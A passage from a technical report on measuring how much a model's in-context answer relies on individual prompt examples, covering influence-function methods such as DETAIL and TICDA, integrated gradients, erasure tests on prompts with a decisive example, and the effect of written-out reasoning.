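3. **Intervene.** Make that change to the prompt and run the whole model again.
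4. **Compare.** Check the measured effects against the predicted ones, and against the predictions of a simpler score such as similarity to the query.

The first step has to use the exact model being studied. Biloš and colleagues examined two versions of Mitra with the same architecture but different training. The best layer for a vote was layer 9 in the first version and layer 12 in the second, where using layer 9 instead lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Testing layers in groups also matters, because TabICLv2's layers can substitute for each other.

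For a model that seems to vote, the second step is easy because relabelling a row should move the probability of its label by the row's weight. For a language model with function-vector heads, a numerical prediction is harder to justify. The analyst can instead predict the order of the effects, for example that corrupting a heavily weighted example's label will lower the answer's probability more than corrupting a lightly weighted example's label.

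Rows with small weights and rows with large weights both need testing. Suppose an analyst relabels four rows for one query and gets these results.

| Row | Weight, and predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Over all four rows, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes is only 0.2, although the weights would have looked reliable if the analyst had tested only row A. Row B has much less effect than its weight predicts, perhaps because earlier layers treat its new label as a mistake when similar rows have the old one. Row D has much more effect than predicted, and its influence may pass through the vectors of other rows before layer 9.

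Four rows are too few to judge a method. A test should cover several dozen rows or examples over many queries, with both labels and a range of weights. This is practical when a table has thousands of rows. If the predictions are accurate on the sample, the analyst can use the weights to rank the remaining rows, then relabel or remove the top few to confirm their effects. For a single prompt with ten examples, measuring the effects directly is simpler.

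## Estimating influence with a fitted substitute model

Removing each row of a 4,096-row table in turn takes 4,096 runs of the model. Measuring the effect of one training point on an ordinary fitted model is harder, because it means fitting the whole model again without that point. Statisticians avoid the refitting with the influence function, which estimates the effect from the model already fitted. DETAIL and TICDA adapt this function to examples in a prompt. They are very fast, but they compute each example's influence on a small regression that stands in for the real model.

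### The ordinary influence function

The formula comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) recount in *Under the Influence*. Take a model whose parameters $\theta$ minimize the average loss over $n$ training points, and give point $z_i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_j L(z_j, \theta) + \varepsilon L(z_i, \theta)$$

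At the minimum the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how the parameters move:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The chain rule then gives the change in the loss on a query $z_q$:

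$$\frac{dL(z_q, \hat\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla L(z_q, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right measures how the training point pushes on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient on the left measures how much that change affects the query. Removing the point corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

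None of this works directly for a prompt example. Adding the example to the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so their derivative with respect to the example's weight is zero, even if the example determines the answer.

### Fitting a regression to the hidden states

*DETAIL* and Benihaddadene and colleagues, who developed TICDA, get around this with a regression from the examples' hidden states (the model's internal vectors) to their labels. It is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Let $m_j$ be the hidden state of example $j$ and $y_j$ its label, written as a list of zeros with a 1 for the right class. The regression chooses the coefficients $B$ that minimize

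$$J(B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lVert B^\top m_j - y_j \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert B \rVert^2$$

Every example contributes to these coefficients, so the influence function applies to them. In TICDA, raising the weight of example $i$ from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$ changes the equations that determine the best coefficients to

$$(H + \varepsilon\, m_i m_i^\top)\,\hat B_\varepsilon = \sum_j m_j y_j^\top + \varepsilon\, m_i y_i^\top, \qquad H = \sum_j m_j m_j^\top + \lambda I$$

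Write $r_i = \hat B^\top m_i - y_i$ for the regression's error on example $i$. Differentiating both sides at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$\frac{d\hat B_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} m_i r_i^\top$$

The loss on the query is half the squared length of its own error $r_q$. Its derivative is therefore $-(m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i)(r_q \cdot r_i)$, and TICDA reverses the sign so that a positive score means the example helps:

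$$s_{iq} = (m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i)\,(r_q \cdot r_i)$$

The factor $m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i$ measures how similar the two hidden states are, adjusted for how many examples lie in similar directions. If many examples lie in the same direction as $m_i$, then $H$ is large in that direction, so the factor is small for each of them.

The factor $r_q \cdot r_i$ compares the regression's errors on the query and the example. If the errors point in the same direction and the hidden states are similar, giving the example more weight reduces both errors. An example that the regression fits perfectly has a score of zero, however similar it is to the query.

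The query's error depends on which label the analyst enters for $y_q$. With the correct label, the score estimates whether the example was useful. To estimate reliance, the analyst has to enter the answer the model gave.

### A one-dimensional case

Suppose each hidden state is a single number for how negative a text sounds, "bar" is coded as 1 and "foo" as −1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Example A is a strong complaint, B is a mild complaint, C is a mild complaint mislabelled as "foo", and D is a pleasant evening. The query is another mild complaint, with a hidden state of 1 and the label "bar".

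Here $H = 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8$, and the single coefficient is $(2 + 1 - 1 + 1)/8 = 0.375$. The regression predicts 0.375 for the query, an error of −0.625. The score for A is $(1 \times 2/8)(-0.625 \times -0.25)$, or 0.039. The removal column in the table comes from refitting the regression with one example left out at a time.

| Example | Hidden state | Label | Error | Score for the query | Rise in query loss after removal | Self-influence |
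|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | +0.039 | +0.086 | 0.031 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.625 | +0.049 | +0.060 | 0.049 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1.375 | −0.107 | −0.103 | 0.236 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.625 | +0.049 | +0.060 | 0.049 |

The scores correctly show that C does harm and the others help. But A has the lowest score of the three helpful examples, although removing it raises the loss most. A score of this kind describes a tiny change in weight, and a removal is a large one. The gap depends on the example's leverage, $h_i = m_i^\top H^{-1} m_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. With the hidden states fixed, the exact effect of a removal on the regression is

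$$\frac{s_{iq}}{1 - h_i} + \frac{(m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i)^2\,\lVert r_i \rVert^2}{2(1 - h_i)^2}$$

A has a leverage of 0.5, so the first term alone doubles its score. The average leverage is below the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With 4,096 examples and 512 dimensions, it is below 0.125, so the correction is usually small. When a prompt has fewer examples than the hidden states have dimensions, leverages can approach 1 and the simple score becomes inaccurate. The exact formula needs no refitting, so there is little reason to use the simple score instead.

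Self-influence, in the last column, treats each example as its own query:

$$T_i = h_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2$$

Self-influence is high when an example's label disagrees with the regression's prediction, especially if few other examples have similar hidden states. Example C's is clearly the highest. In this case, the order of the four examples by self-influence is the reverse of their order by removal effect on the query. The formula for $T_i$ doesn't contain the query.

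### Does the regression behave like the model?

These scores describe the model only if removing an example affects the regression as it would affect the model and leaves the hidden states almost unchanged.

*DETAIL* bases its regression on the theory that transformers internally fit something like a regression. The evidence for that theory is mixed, and the effect of example order counts against its simplest versions. Shen and colleagues propose a formal test in which reordering the examples must change an algorithm's output by as much as it changes the model's if the algorithm is equivalent to in-context learning. A regression on the raw texts would fail this test because it ignores order.

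A regression on hidden states could pass, since reordering a prompt changes the language model's hidden states and therefore the fit. Experiments are needed to test whether the fit changes in the same way as the model's answer.

It also matters where the hidden states come from. DETAIL takes them from the last token before each label, usually in a middle layer, so that an example's own label can't leak into its vector. TICDA takes TabICLv2's row vectors from before the layers that do the in-context learning, so the regression has to substitute for all of those layers. For TabDPT, the other tabular model it tests, TICDA takes the vectors after 16 of 32 layers. Both models use the labels to compute a labelled row's vector, but the query has no label. The labelled rows may therefore be easier for the regression to fit than the query.

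The results can also depend on the model. On Mamba-2.8b, a language model that doesn't use attention, DETAIL's self-influence was close to chance at finding mislabelled examples in two of four datasets. The paper suggests that the model was too small to form the internal regression, and notes that DETAIL was not designed for this architecture.

### Do the hidden states stay the same?

TICDA computes the hidden states once, from the full table, and treats them as fixed. To test this assumption, Benihaddadene and colleagues removed single rows from tables of different sizes, reran TabICLv2, and measured how much the remaining rows' hidden states changed. The results table gives the median change across those rows, as a percentage of a hidden state's length, averaged over four datasets.

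| Rows in the table | Change after removing one row |
|---|---|
| 512 | 2.90% |
| 1,024 | 1.73% |
| 2,048 | 0.89% |
| 4,096 | 0.48% |
| 8,192 | 0.24% |

The query's hidden state changed by almost the same amounts. Removing a mislabelled row caused a change 1.6 to 1.8 times as large, which is a problem for a method often used to find such rows.

A 0.5% change in the hidden states can matter because the effect that TICDA estimates is also tiny. As a table grows, $H$ grows too, so the influence of one row on the regression shrinks at roughly the same rate as the change in the hidden states. Suppose removing a row changes the coefficients just enough to lower a prediction from 0.800 to 0.799. If the removal also shrank the query's hidden state by 0.5%, the prediction would fall by another 0.004, four times the effect that the score includes. The hidden state could equally change in a direction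 that the regression ignores, which would not affect the prediction.

The size of the change in the hidden states is therefore not enough to answer the question. Benihaddadene and colleagues describe a better test, which compares the effect of removing an example when the hidden states are held fixed with the effect when they are recomputed, but they report only how far the hidden states moved.

The measurements don't support the assumption for a ten-example prompt. The change falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, and extending that trend from 512 rows down to ten would give a change of about 150%, larger than the hidden states themselves. A trend from large tables may not hold for a short prompt in a different kind of model, so this figure is not a forecast, but it shows how far ten examples are from the conditions in which anyone has checked the assumption.

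In a language model that reads from left to right, removing the seventh of ten examples can't change the hidden states of the first six, so the assumption holds exactly for those. But it can change the hidden states of the last three examples and the query. Bakalova and colleagues found that later examples can carry information from earlier ones, and a method that holds the hidden states fixed would credit that information to the later example.

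### The tests of DETAIL in 2024

The original tests of DETAIL used prompts with 20 examples and replaced the real labels with meaningless letters from A to E, so the models had to learn the labels from the prompt. The experimenters scored the examples for a query, then removed or mislabelled those with the highest or lowest scores. The main models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, which are now several generations old. The table shows Llama-2-13B's accuracy after they changed ten of the 20 examples. AG News has four labels and the other datasets have two.

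| Dataset | Remove highest | Remove random | Remove lowest | Mislabel highest | Mislabel random | Mislabel lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 26.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 17.5% | 38.5% | 56.5% |
| SST-2 | 65.5% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 63.5% | 69.0% | 79.5% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 42.0% |
| Subj | 57.0% | 57.5% | 70.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Vicuna-7B followed the same pattern. The scores clearly had some connection with what the models used, at least for groups of ten examples.

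Shared labels could explain much of the pattern, though. The scores used the query's correct label, and the product $r_q \cdot r_i$ tends to be higher for examples that share it. If the regression gave each of the four AG News labels a value of 0.25, the product would be 0.75 for examples with the query's label and −0.25 for the others. A random prompt of 20 has about five examples of each label, so removing the ten highest-scoring examples could remove nearly every example with the query's label. Accuracy would then fall even if the hidden states contributed nothing. A fair control would remove as many examples of each label as the score-based removal, but choose them at random.

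### Why DETAIL failed in the TICDA comparison

In October 2026, Benihaddadene and colleagues compared several methods on 38 tabular datasets with up to 4,096 labelled rows. They measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the effects of removing single rows.

| Method | TabDPT | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| DETAIL | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| TICDA | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DemoShapley | 0.91 | 0.65 |

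DETAIL's scores were almost unrelated to the removal effects. TICDA did about as well as DemoShapley on one model and somewhat worse on the other, but it took under three seconds per dataset, at most a hundredth of DemoShapley's time.

One cause may be a difference in the formulas. DETAIL counts the whole ridge penalty as part of each example's loss, so it uses $m_i r_i^\top + \lambda \hat B$ where TICDA uses $m_i r_i^\top$. Removing that loss from the regression removes the penalty along with the example, but the goal is to estimate the effect of removing only the example. At the best fit, $\lambda \hat B$ equals minus the sum of $m_j r_j^\top$ over all the examples, so the gradient that DETAIL assigns to example $i$ is minus the sum of the gradients of all the other examples.

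In the four-example case, both formulas rank the examples in the same order when $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 10$, TICDA gives the mislabelled example C a score of −0.057. DETAIL gives it +0.163, the highest of the four, even though removing C would still lower the loss on the query.

The comparison also ran DETAIL with $\lambda = 10$, while the original tests on language models used 1.0 for removals and $10^{-9}$ for finding mislabelled examples. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the number and size of the hidden states, so it is hard to say how much this difference mattered. DETAIL was also designed for 20 examples in thousands of dimensions, but the comparison gave it thousands of rows in a few hundred dimensions.

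Finally, the two papers tested the scores on different tasks. Choosing a group of ten examples that lowers accuracy is easier than ranking the separate effects of thousands of rows, particularly when the score already contains the right answer. The comparison is good evidence against using DETAIL on tables, at least with those settings. It doesn't overturn the results on prompts or show that TICDA, which succeeded on tables, would work on a prompt.

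### Which removal effect does TICDA predict?

The correlation of 0.67 on TabICLv2 is for self-influence, the version that doesn't use a query. When Benihaddadene and colleagues instead used the query score, averaged over a set of queries, the correlation was only 0.33.

They define a removal effect as the change in the loss on a labelled query, but they don't specify which queries they used for the correlations. If each row served as its own query, the correlation of 0.67 means that self-influence predicts how much worse the model does on a row's own label when that row is removed, and the query score was tested on something it wasn't designed to predict. If the queries were separate test rows, a score that ignores the query surprisingly predicted the removal effect better than one that uses it.

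The first reading seems more likely. Mislabelled rows have high self-influence, and removing one should usually lower the loss on other queries, so the correlation would probably be negative if the queries were separate. On either reading, 0.67 is not evidence that the model relied on a particular row for a particular answer. The 0.33 figure is more relevant, but it comes from scores averaged over many queries.

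The correlations on TabICLv2 also come from tables in which the researchers had mislabelled 20% of the rows. If a score and the removal effects both rank all of those rows first, their rank correlation is 0.48 even if their rankings are otherwise unrelated. Much of the 0.67 could therefore come from separating wrong labels from right ones. Reporting the correlation among only the correctly labelled rows would show how much agreement remains.

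### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Influence functions have a poor record at their most common use, estimating how training data affects a neural network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For a very small network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters, but 0.508 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The estimates also got worse as networks got deeper. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined such experiments and the procedures for validating the estimates, and considered the proposed reason for the fragility still unclear.

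One problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached a single, well-defined minimum, which is rarely true of a neural network. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that is always invertible. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the result then measures something other than the effect of training without a given point. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes it as the effect of changing the loss on that point while a penalty keeps the parameters and outputs close to where they were.

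DETAIL and TICDA avoid these problems because ridge regression has exactly one minimum. *DETAIL* cites Basu and colleagues as a reason for including the penalty. The uncertainty now lies in substituting the regression for the model, since an estimate that is perfectly accurate for the regression may still be wrong about the model.

A newer experiment shows that the estimates can be right on average but uneven across cases. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without all the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked whether the ten sentences rated most influential came from the removed set. With the best method and the largest training set, up to 86% did for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself", and at most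 35% did for facts. A simple search for shared words found the right sentences for reflexives every time.

A related study of grammar, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), warns that influence scores don't predict the size of a retraining effect and may miss redundancy within a group of sentences. Removing examples from a prompt one at a time also misses redundancy, so replacing those removals with an estimate doesn't solve this problem.

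One advantage of prompts over training data is that an example's true effect is easy to measure. Basu and colleagues found that on the large image dataset ImageNet, even the effects measured by retraining were noisy. Removing an example from a prompt requires no retraining, so the analyst can run the same model again and compare its probabilities.

### What finding mislabelled examples proves

TICDA is good at finding wrong labels, which makes it useful for cleaning tables. Given a random mislabelled row and a random correctly labelled row, self-influence ranks the mislabelled one higher 88% of the time on TabDPT and 89% on TabICLv2.

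Self-influence is weak evidence about reliance because it uses only the hidden states and labels of the examples. A mislabelled row can score very high even if the model ignores it for the query in question, and a row that matters a lot can score low if its label fits well with the others, as A did in the four-example case.

The experiments with *DETAIL* show this difference directly. The researchers mislabelled four of the 20 examples in each prompt and ranked the examples by self-influence and by removal effect. Self-influence found the mislabelled examples far more often than chance, while removal effects did little better than chance. If the removal effects were accurate, most of the mislabelled examples were not the ones the answer depended on.

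Scores computed with one model can also improve another model's predictions. Benihaddadene and colleagues used TabICLv2 to rank rows by their average score over a validation set, then removed the lower half from the tables they gave to a different model, TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3's balanced accuracy, which counts every class equally, rose from 59.0% to 64.4%, while removing half the rows at random lowered it to 56.6%. Because TabPFN-3 had no part in computing the scores, the improvement must come from something about the data that affects several models, so it can't show what one particular model relied on.

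The analyst can test whether the model relies on a suspicious label by correcting it, rerunning the model on the same query and checking whether the answer or its probability changes. In a large table, the query score can narrow the search, as long as the analyst enters the model's own answer as the query's label. Removing the 20 highest-scoring rows and 20 random rows for comparison, one at a time, takes 40 runs instead of 4,096.

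## Testing a score on prompts with one decisive example

The removal effects used to judge ContextCite, AT2 and TICDA come from the model itself, so nobody knew in advance which examples should score highest. Another way to test a score is to build prompts in which a single example determines the answer, then check whether the score ranks it first. The designer knows which example it is, so the test doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which examples look relevant.

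### Building the prompts

*Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which most examples fit two rules. In its add-or-multiply task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", so the rule could be to add two letters or double the number of letters. One further example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", rules out doubling. The query is "i", so the right answer is "iii". If "vvv" became six letters instead of five, the rule would be doubling and the right answer would be "ii".

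In a prompt with ten examples, nine are ambiguous and one is decisive. Four other tasks work the same way. Each decisive example in the table supports the first rule but would support the second if it had the opposite label.

| Task | First rule | Second rule | Decisive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Give the letter in a fixed position, such as the third | Give the letter that differs from the rest | "k i k k" gives "k" |
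| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like" | True if the object is a city | "like" with an animal is true |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing" | True if the sentence starts with "The" | "A" with an "-ing" verb is true |
| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective | True if the sentence is in title case | An adjective without title case is true |

The sixth task, associative recall, is a simple control. Each example pairs a word or letter with a number, and the query repeats one of the words or letters. The task is designed so that comparing each example's text with the query finds the right example.

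In the ambiguous tasks, the decisive example could appear anywhere except first. If it came first, the second example would instead settle the rule for a model reading from left to right.

### The right scores for an ideal learner

Suppose a learner gets the answer right only if it has the decisive example and at least one other to compare it with. A right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Removing the decisive example from the full prompt then has an effect of 1, and removing any other example has an effect of 0.

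For the Shapley values, the decisive example adds 1 unless it comes first, which happens in a tenth of the orders in which the ten examples could arrive. An ambiguous example adds 1 only if the decisive one comes first and it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{decisive}} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9, \qquad \phi_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{90}$$

The ten values add up to 1. With 100 examples, they would be 0.99 for the decisive example and 1/9,900 for each of the others. Removal effects and Shapley values often rank examples differently, but here both put the decisive example far ahead, so a score that misses it agrees with neither measure.

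Ye and colleagues counted how often each score ranked the decisive example first and how often in the top two. They used the second measure because a model has to compare the decisive example with another one. With ten examples, random ranking would succeed 10% of the time on the first measure and 20% on the second.

### The scores in the comparison

Let $D$ be the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the rival answer, which is the one the other rule would give. Ye and colleagues computed these scores for each example $i$:

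- Erasure is the removal effect on $D$, measured by masking the whole example at every layer.
- Gradient norm measures how sensitive $D$ is to small changes in the example's token vectors. It is $\sum_{s \in E_i} \lVert \nabla_{x_s} D \rVert_1$, where $x_s$ is the input vector of token $s$ and the norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries.
- Input times gradient is $\sum_{s \in E_i} x_s \cdot \nabla_{x_s} D$, which can be negative.
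- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $X'$ to the real input $X$, then multiplies it by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_{s \in E_i} (x_s - x'_s) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_s}\, p\bigl(y \mid X' + \alpha(X - X')\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

- Summed attention adds up the attention weights on the example's tokens.
- "Self-answer" means asking the model which example was most helpful.

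They also included edit distance, which picks the example whose text is closest to the query with its answer filled in.

Integrated gradients addresses a weakness of plain gradients that the course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* call saturation. Suppose an output is $\min(x, 1)$ and the input is 2. A small change to the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient and input times gradient are both 0. But replacing the input with 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline, here 0, to the input and multiplies the average by the change in input. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In general, the scores of all the input tokens add up to the difference between the output on the real input and on the baseline.

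### Which scores found the decisive example

The tests used six models: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. Prompts had 10, 50 or 100 examples, and each task had 360 different items, half for each rule in the ambiguous tasks. Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on each task with separate words and letters, so that they would reliably use the decisive example. Afterwards, Gemma-2-2B answered at least 98% of the ten-example prompts correctly in every task. Ye and colleagues scored only the items that a model answered correctly.

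Erasure generally worked best. Among the gradient-based scores, gradient norm was best on most tasks, especially by the top-two measure, and integrated gradients was worst on all six. Summed attention did poorly. Edit distance was fairly strong, though gradient norm often beat it. No score did well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title, and some often failed even on associative recall. Using each example's highest token score instead of the sum changed the results little. The models without fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, with lower scores on the three hard tasks.

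Gradient-based scores tended to get worse as models got larger, while self-answer got better, mainly on linear-or-distinct and associative recall. On Gemma-2-2B, self-answer got steadily worse as the number of examples grew. Gradient-based scores held steady or improved, even though the chance of picking the decisive example in two random tries falls from 20% with ten examples to 2% with 100. A score that passes on a small model with ten examples therefore needs another test before anyone uses it on a large model with 100.

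The design of the add-or-multiply task could make some scores look better than they are. Adding two and doubling give the same result only when the input has exactly two letters, so every ambiguous example has two letters and the decisive example is the only one of a different length. A score that responds to anything unusual could find it without tracking the rule. In verb-object, where no score did well, the decisive example uses the same kinds of words as the others in a new combination. This difference may explain the gap, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

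Leaving out wrong answers also limits what the test can show. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested attribution scores on 500 prompts in which a known chain of facts leads to the answer. The scores concentrated on that chain well above chance and stayed there even when the model answered incorrectly. High scores on the right part of a prompt therefore don't show that the model used that part correctly.

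### Why erasure missed the decisive example

Erasure didn't always find the decisive example, though it should if nobody can choose between the rules without that example. To see why, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and checked which answers Gemma-2-2B gave. The last column shows how often erasure ranked the decisive example first.

| Task | Still right when the first rule was correct | Still right when the second rule was correct | Erasure success |
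|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
| Pos-title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |

In linear-or-distinct, the model almost always chose by position when the examples fit both rules. When position was the correct rule, it got 98% of the items right even without the decisive example. The same happened with the verb rule and the tense rule. Ye and colleagues call these defaults inductive biases, meaning here the preferences a model defaults to when the examples don't settle which rule is correct.

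The two accuracies in each row add up to about 100%, because an answer that is wrong under one rule is right under the other. Removing the decisive example therefore changed the answer in about half the items in every task, however strong the default was. Erasure succeeded in about half the items in four of the five tasks.

Add-or-multiply is the exception, probably because erasure measures changes in probability as well as changes of answer. If removing the decisive example makes the model unsure, the probability of the right answer falls even when that answer is still the most likely one. In pos-title, the model split its answers about as evenly as in add-or-multiply, but erasure did no better than it did when the model had a strong default. Perhaps the model gave one answer a high probability on each prompt but applied different rules on different prompts. The accuracies alone can't show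 this, so an analyst should record the probabilities too.

### A failed score or a correct finding?

When the default rule is correct, the model would have given the same answer without the decisive example. By this report's definition, the model did not rely on that example under removal, so a low erasure score is correct. Ye and colleagues count the low score as a miss because the example contains the information that makes the answer right.

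Changing the example's label gives a different result from removing the example. If the label for "vvv" has six letters instead of five, the prompt becomes an item for the other rule, and Gemma-2-2B answered nearly all the items for both rules correctly. So by the relabelling test, the model relied on the decisive example in almost every case, including those where removing it had no effect.

The two effects have an exact relationship. Make two versions of a prompt that differ only in the decisive example's label. Removing that example from either version leaves the same prompt. Let $g$ be the probability of the first rule's answer minus that of the second rule's answer on this shared prompt. If the corresponding gaps in favour of the correct answer are $a$ and $b$ in the two full versions, the removal effects are

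$$a - g \qquad \text{and} \qquad b + g$$

The two removal effects add up to $a + b$, which is the effect of relabelling on the gap. The default $g$ only determines how this total is split between the two versions. With $a = b = 1$ and a strong default of $g = 0.98$, the removal effects are 0.02 and 1.98. Their average is 1, as it would be for any other value of $g$.

Shapley values have the same problem. Suppose the default rule is correct and any single example is enough to show the learner what kind of task it is. Then each of the ten examples has a Shapley value of 0.1, including the decisive one.

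One could remove a model's default by fine-tuning it on ambiguous prompts, with each answer correct half the time. Erasure would probably then do better, but the results would apply to a model that behaves differently from the original. Testing both versions of each prompt avoids this problem.

### Two findings about integrated gradients

Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion than Ye and colleagues in their 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that integrated gradients reliably captures the influence of individual examples, and that later examples generally score higher, as in studies that don't use gradients.

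In theory, integrated gradients should do very well on a decisive example. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1, and suppose the ideal learner's output at $t$ is its average score when each of the ten examples is present with probability $t$. The output responds to the decisive example in proportion to the chance that some other example is present, and to an ambiguous example in proportion to the chance that the decisive one is present and the other eight are not. Integrating gives

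$$\int_0^1 \bigl(1 - (1-t)^9\bigr)\,dt = 0.9, \qquad \int_0^1 t(1-t)^8\,dt = \frac{1}{90}$$

These are the Shapley values again. The poor results must therefore come from how real models behave along the path.

Ye and colleagues used zero vectors as the baseline, so the path shrinks every token vector in the prompt. They suggest that a prompt halfway along this path no longer represents the same task. It may not represent half-present examples either, because the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models in the test rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer. Halving every input vector therefore barely changes what that layer receives.

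In an earlier paper, *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) raised the related objection that points on a straight line between two word vectors may be far from any real word. They replaced the line with a path that stays close to real words, which gave better results in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The models were sentiment classifiers reading single reviews, so the improvement may not carry over to prompts with examples.

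The baseline also determines what the scores measure. With an all-zero baseline, the scores divide up the difference in output between the whole prompt and a blank input, and the query gets a share. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) treats each example as one unit and uses the prompt without examples as the baseline, so the scores divide up the total effect of the examples. In its film-review case, all the examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", even though the review was favourable. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the vector of an end-of-sequence token as the baseline. Ye and colleagues also tried padding tokens and found that they did consistently worse than zero vectors on Gemma-2-2B.

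Ye and colleagues gave integrated gradients another disadvantage. For erasure, gradient norm and input times gradient, they measured the gap between the right answer and its rival, but for integrated gradients they used only the probability of the right answer.

The two papers also used different tests. Datta and colleagues studied biases in how models use examples, including position bias, whereas Ye and colleagues tested whether a score could identify one decisive example placed at random. A score that rose towards the end of the prompt would agree with the finding that later examples matter more, but it would rank the decisive example first only 11% of the time, because that example is equally likely to be in any of nine positions.

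Agreement about position is also weak evidence because attribution methods have their own position preferences. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measured these preferences in models that detect causal statements. On the same model and class of sentences, the bias was 0.11 for one method and 0.01 for another. In Ye and colleagues' tests, most scores favoured examples near the beginning or end on some tasks.

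Both findings could be correct. Integrated gradients may track broad differences in influence between examples but miss the one example that determines the rule. Testing this would require running both kinds of prompt with the same model, baseline and output. Memory is also an obstacle. *ICE* (2026), which compares attribution methods, left out integrated gradients for language models with 7 billion parameters or more because the method needed too much memory.

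For most users, the results favour erasure for prompts with ten examples. Gradient norm is a reasonable way to shortlist examples in longer prompts, but it does not show whether an example makes the model's answer more or less likely, or how large the effect of removing it would be.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

All of these scores explain an answer that comes directly after the query. Many models write out their reasoning first, and the answer can then depend on that text more than on the examples.

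Ye and colleagues tested this on an add-or-multiply task with Gemma-2-27B-IT, a model trained to follow instructions. Nine examples turned 2 into 4, and the decisive one turned 1 into 3. The rule was therefore to add 2, so the right answer to the query 3 was 5. They computed the scores for the final answer and measured what share of the total went to the model's own reasoning.

| Score | Decisive example first | Decisive example in top two | Share of total on the reasoning |
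|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Erasure did no better than chance, and gradient norm clearly beat chance only on the top-two measure. The shares in the last column also depend on how the analyst combines token scores. Using each part's highest token score instead of the sum reduced the reasoning's share from 42.9% to 7.5% for integrated gradients but left it at 82.1% for erasure.

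A low erasure score makes sense here because once the model has written that the rule is to add two, it can get from 3 to 5 without looking at the examples again. Suppose hiding the decisive example while keeping the reasoning lowers the probability of "5" from 0.99 to 0.98. If the model instead writes new reasoning without that example, it may settle on doubling half the time, and the probability of "5" falls to about 0.5. The direct effect on the last step is 0.01, but the total effect is about 0.49. When people say the model relied on the example for its answer, they usually mean the total effect.

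Measuring the total effect is simple but takes more computation. The analyst removes or relabels the example, lets the model write its reasoning again, and repeats this enough times to estimate how often the answer changes.

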